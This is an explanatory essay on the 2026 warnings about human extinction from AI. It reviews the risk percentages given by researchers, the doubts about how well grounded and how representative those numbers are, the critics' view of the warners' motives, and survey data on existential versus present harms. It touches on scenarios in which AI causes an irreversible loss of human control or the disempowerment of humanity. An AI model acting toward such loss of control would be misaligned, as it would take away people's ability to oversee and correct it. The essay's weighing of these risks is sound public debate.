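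The warnings of 2026 were more specific. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary above the article changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to little more than three.

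In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knew how to estimate the chance.

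*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. That would be about 33 per cent a year, compared with about 1 per cent a year for a 10 per cent risk over a decade.

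These people know the technology well, but they are not a random sample of experts. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed Irving on video, along with 11 other current and former staff of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the 12 through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Another of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. At the other extreme from Williams, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

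### Guesses, motives and present harms

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Hinton largely agrees, and has described anyone's estimate, including his own, as a wild guess. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against a record of past extinctions, but a wild guess can still affect what a sensible person does. If five engineers guessed that a plane had between a 1 and a 20 per cent chance of crashing, passengers who heard them would be right to stay off it, even if the engineers couldn't justify their numbers.

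A government doesn't need a precise probability before it acts. Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities but still recommended research, planning and international cooperation. Abbass also wants governments to regulate AI. Probabilities matter more when a government decides how much to give up for safety, because a one-in-ten risk would justify much greater sacrifices than a one-in-a-million risk.

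Some critics distrust the motives of the people who give the warnings. A company might want investors to think its products are immensely powerful, or might welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. This suspicion applies less easily to Coxon, who had resigned, and it applies equally to company leaders who say the danger is small.

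Optimists also point out that people have usually fixed problems before the predicted disaster arrived, as with the Y2K computer bug. But programmers fixed that bug because they took the warnings seriously, and they knew exactly what was wrong.

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and job losses. AI researchers often put other problems first. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the main danger of the next ten years, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Malicious use came first, with 38 per cent, although more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher.

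Experts also see plenty of reason for concern about severe disasters that fall short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks, including false information and unemployment. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed, with a catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

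Concern about extinction from AI doesn't necessarily reduce concern about its present harms. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of researchers thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. Hoes and Gilardi measured stated worries, not how lawmakers divide their time or foundations divide their money.
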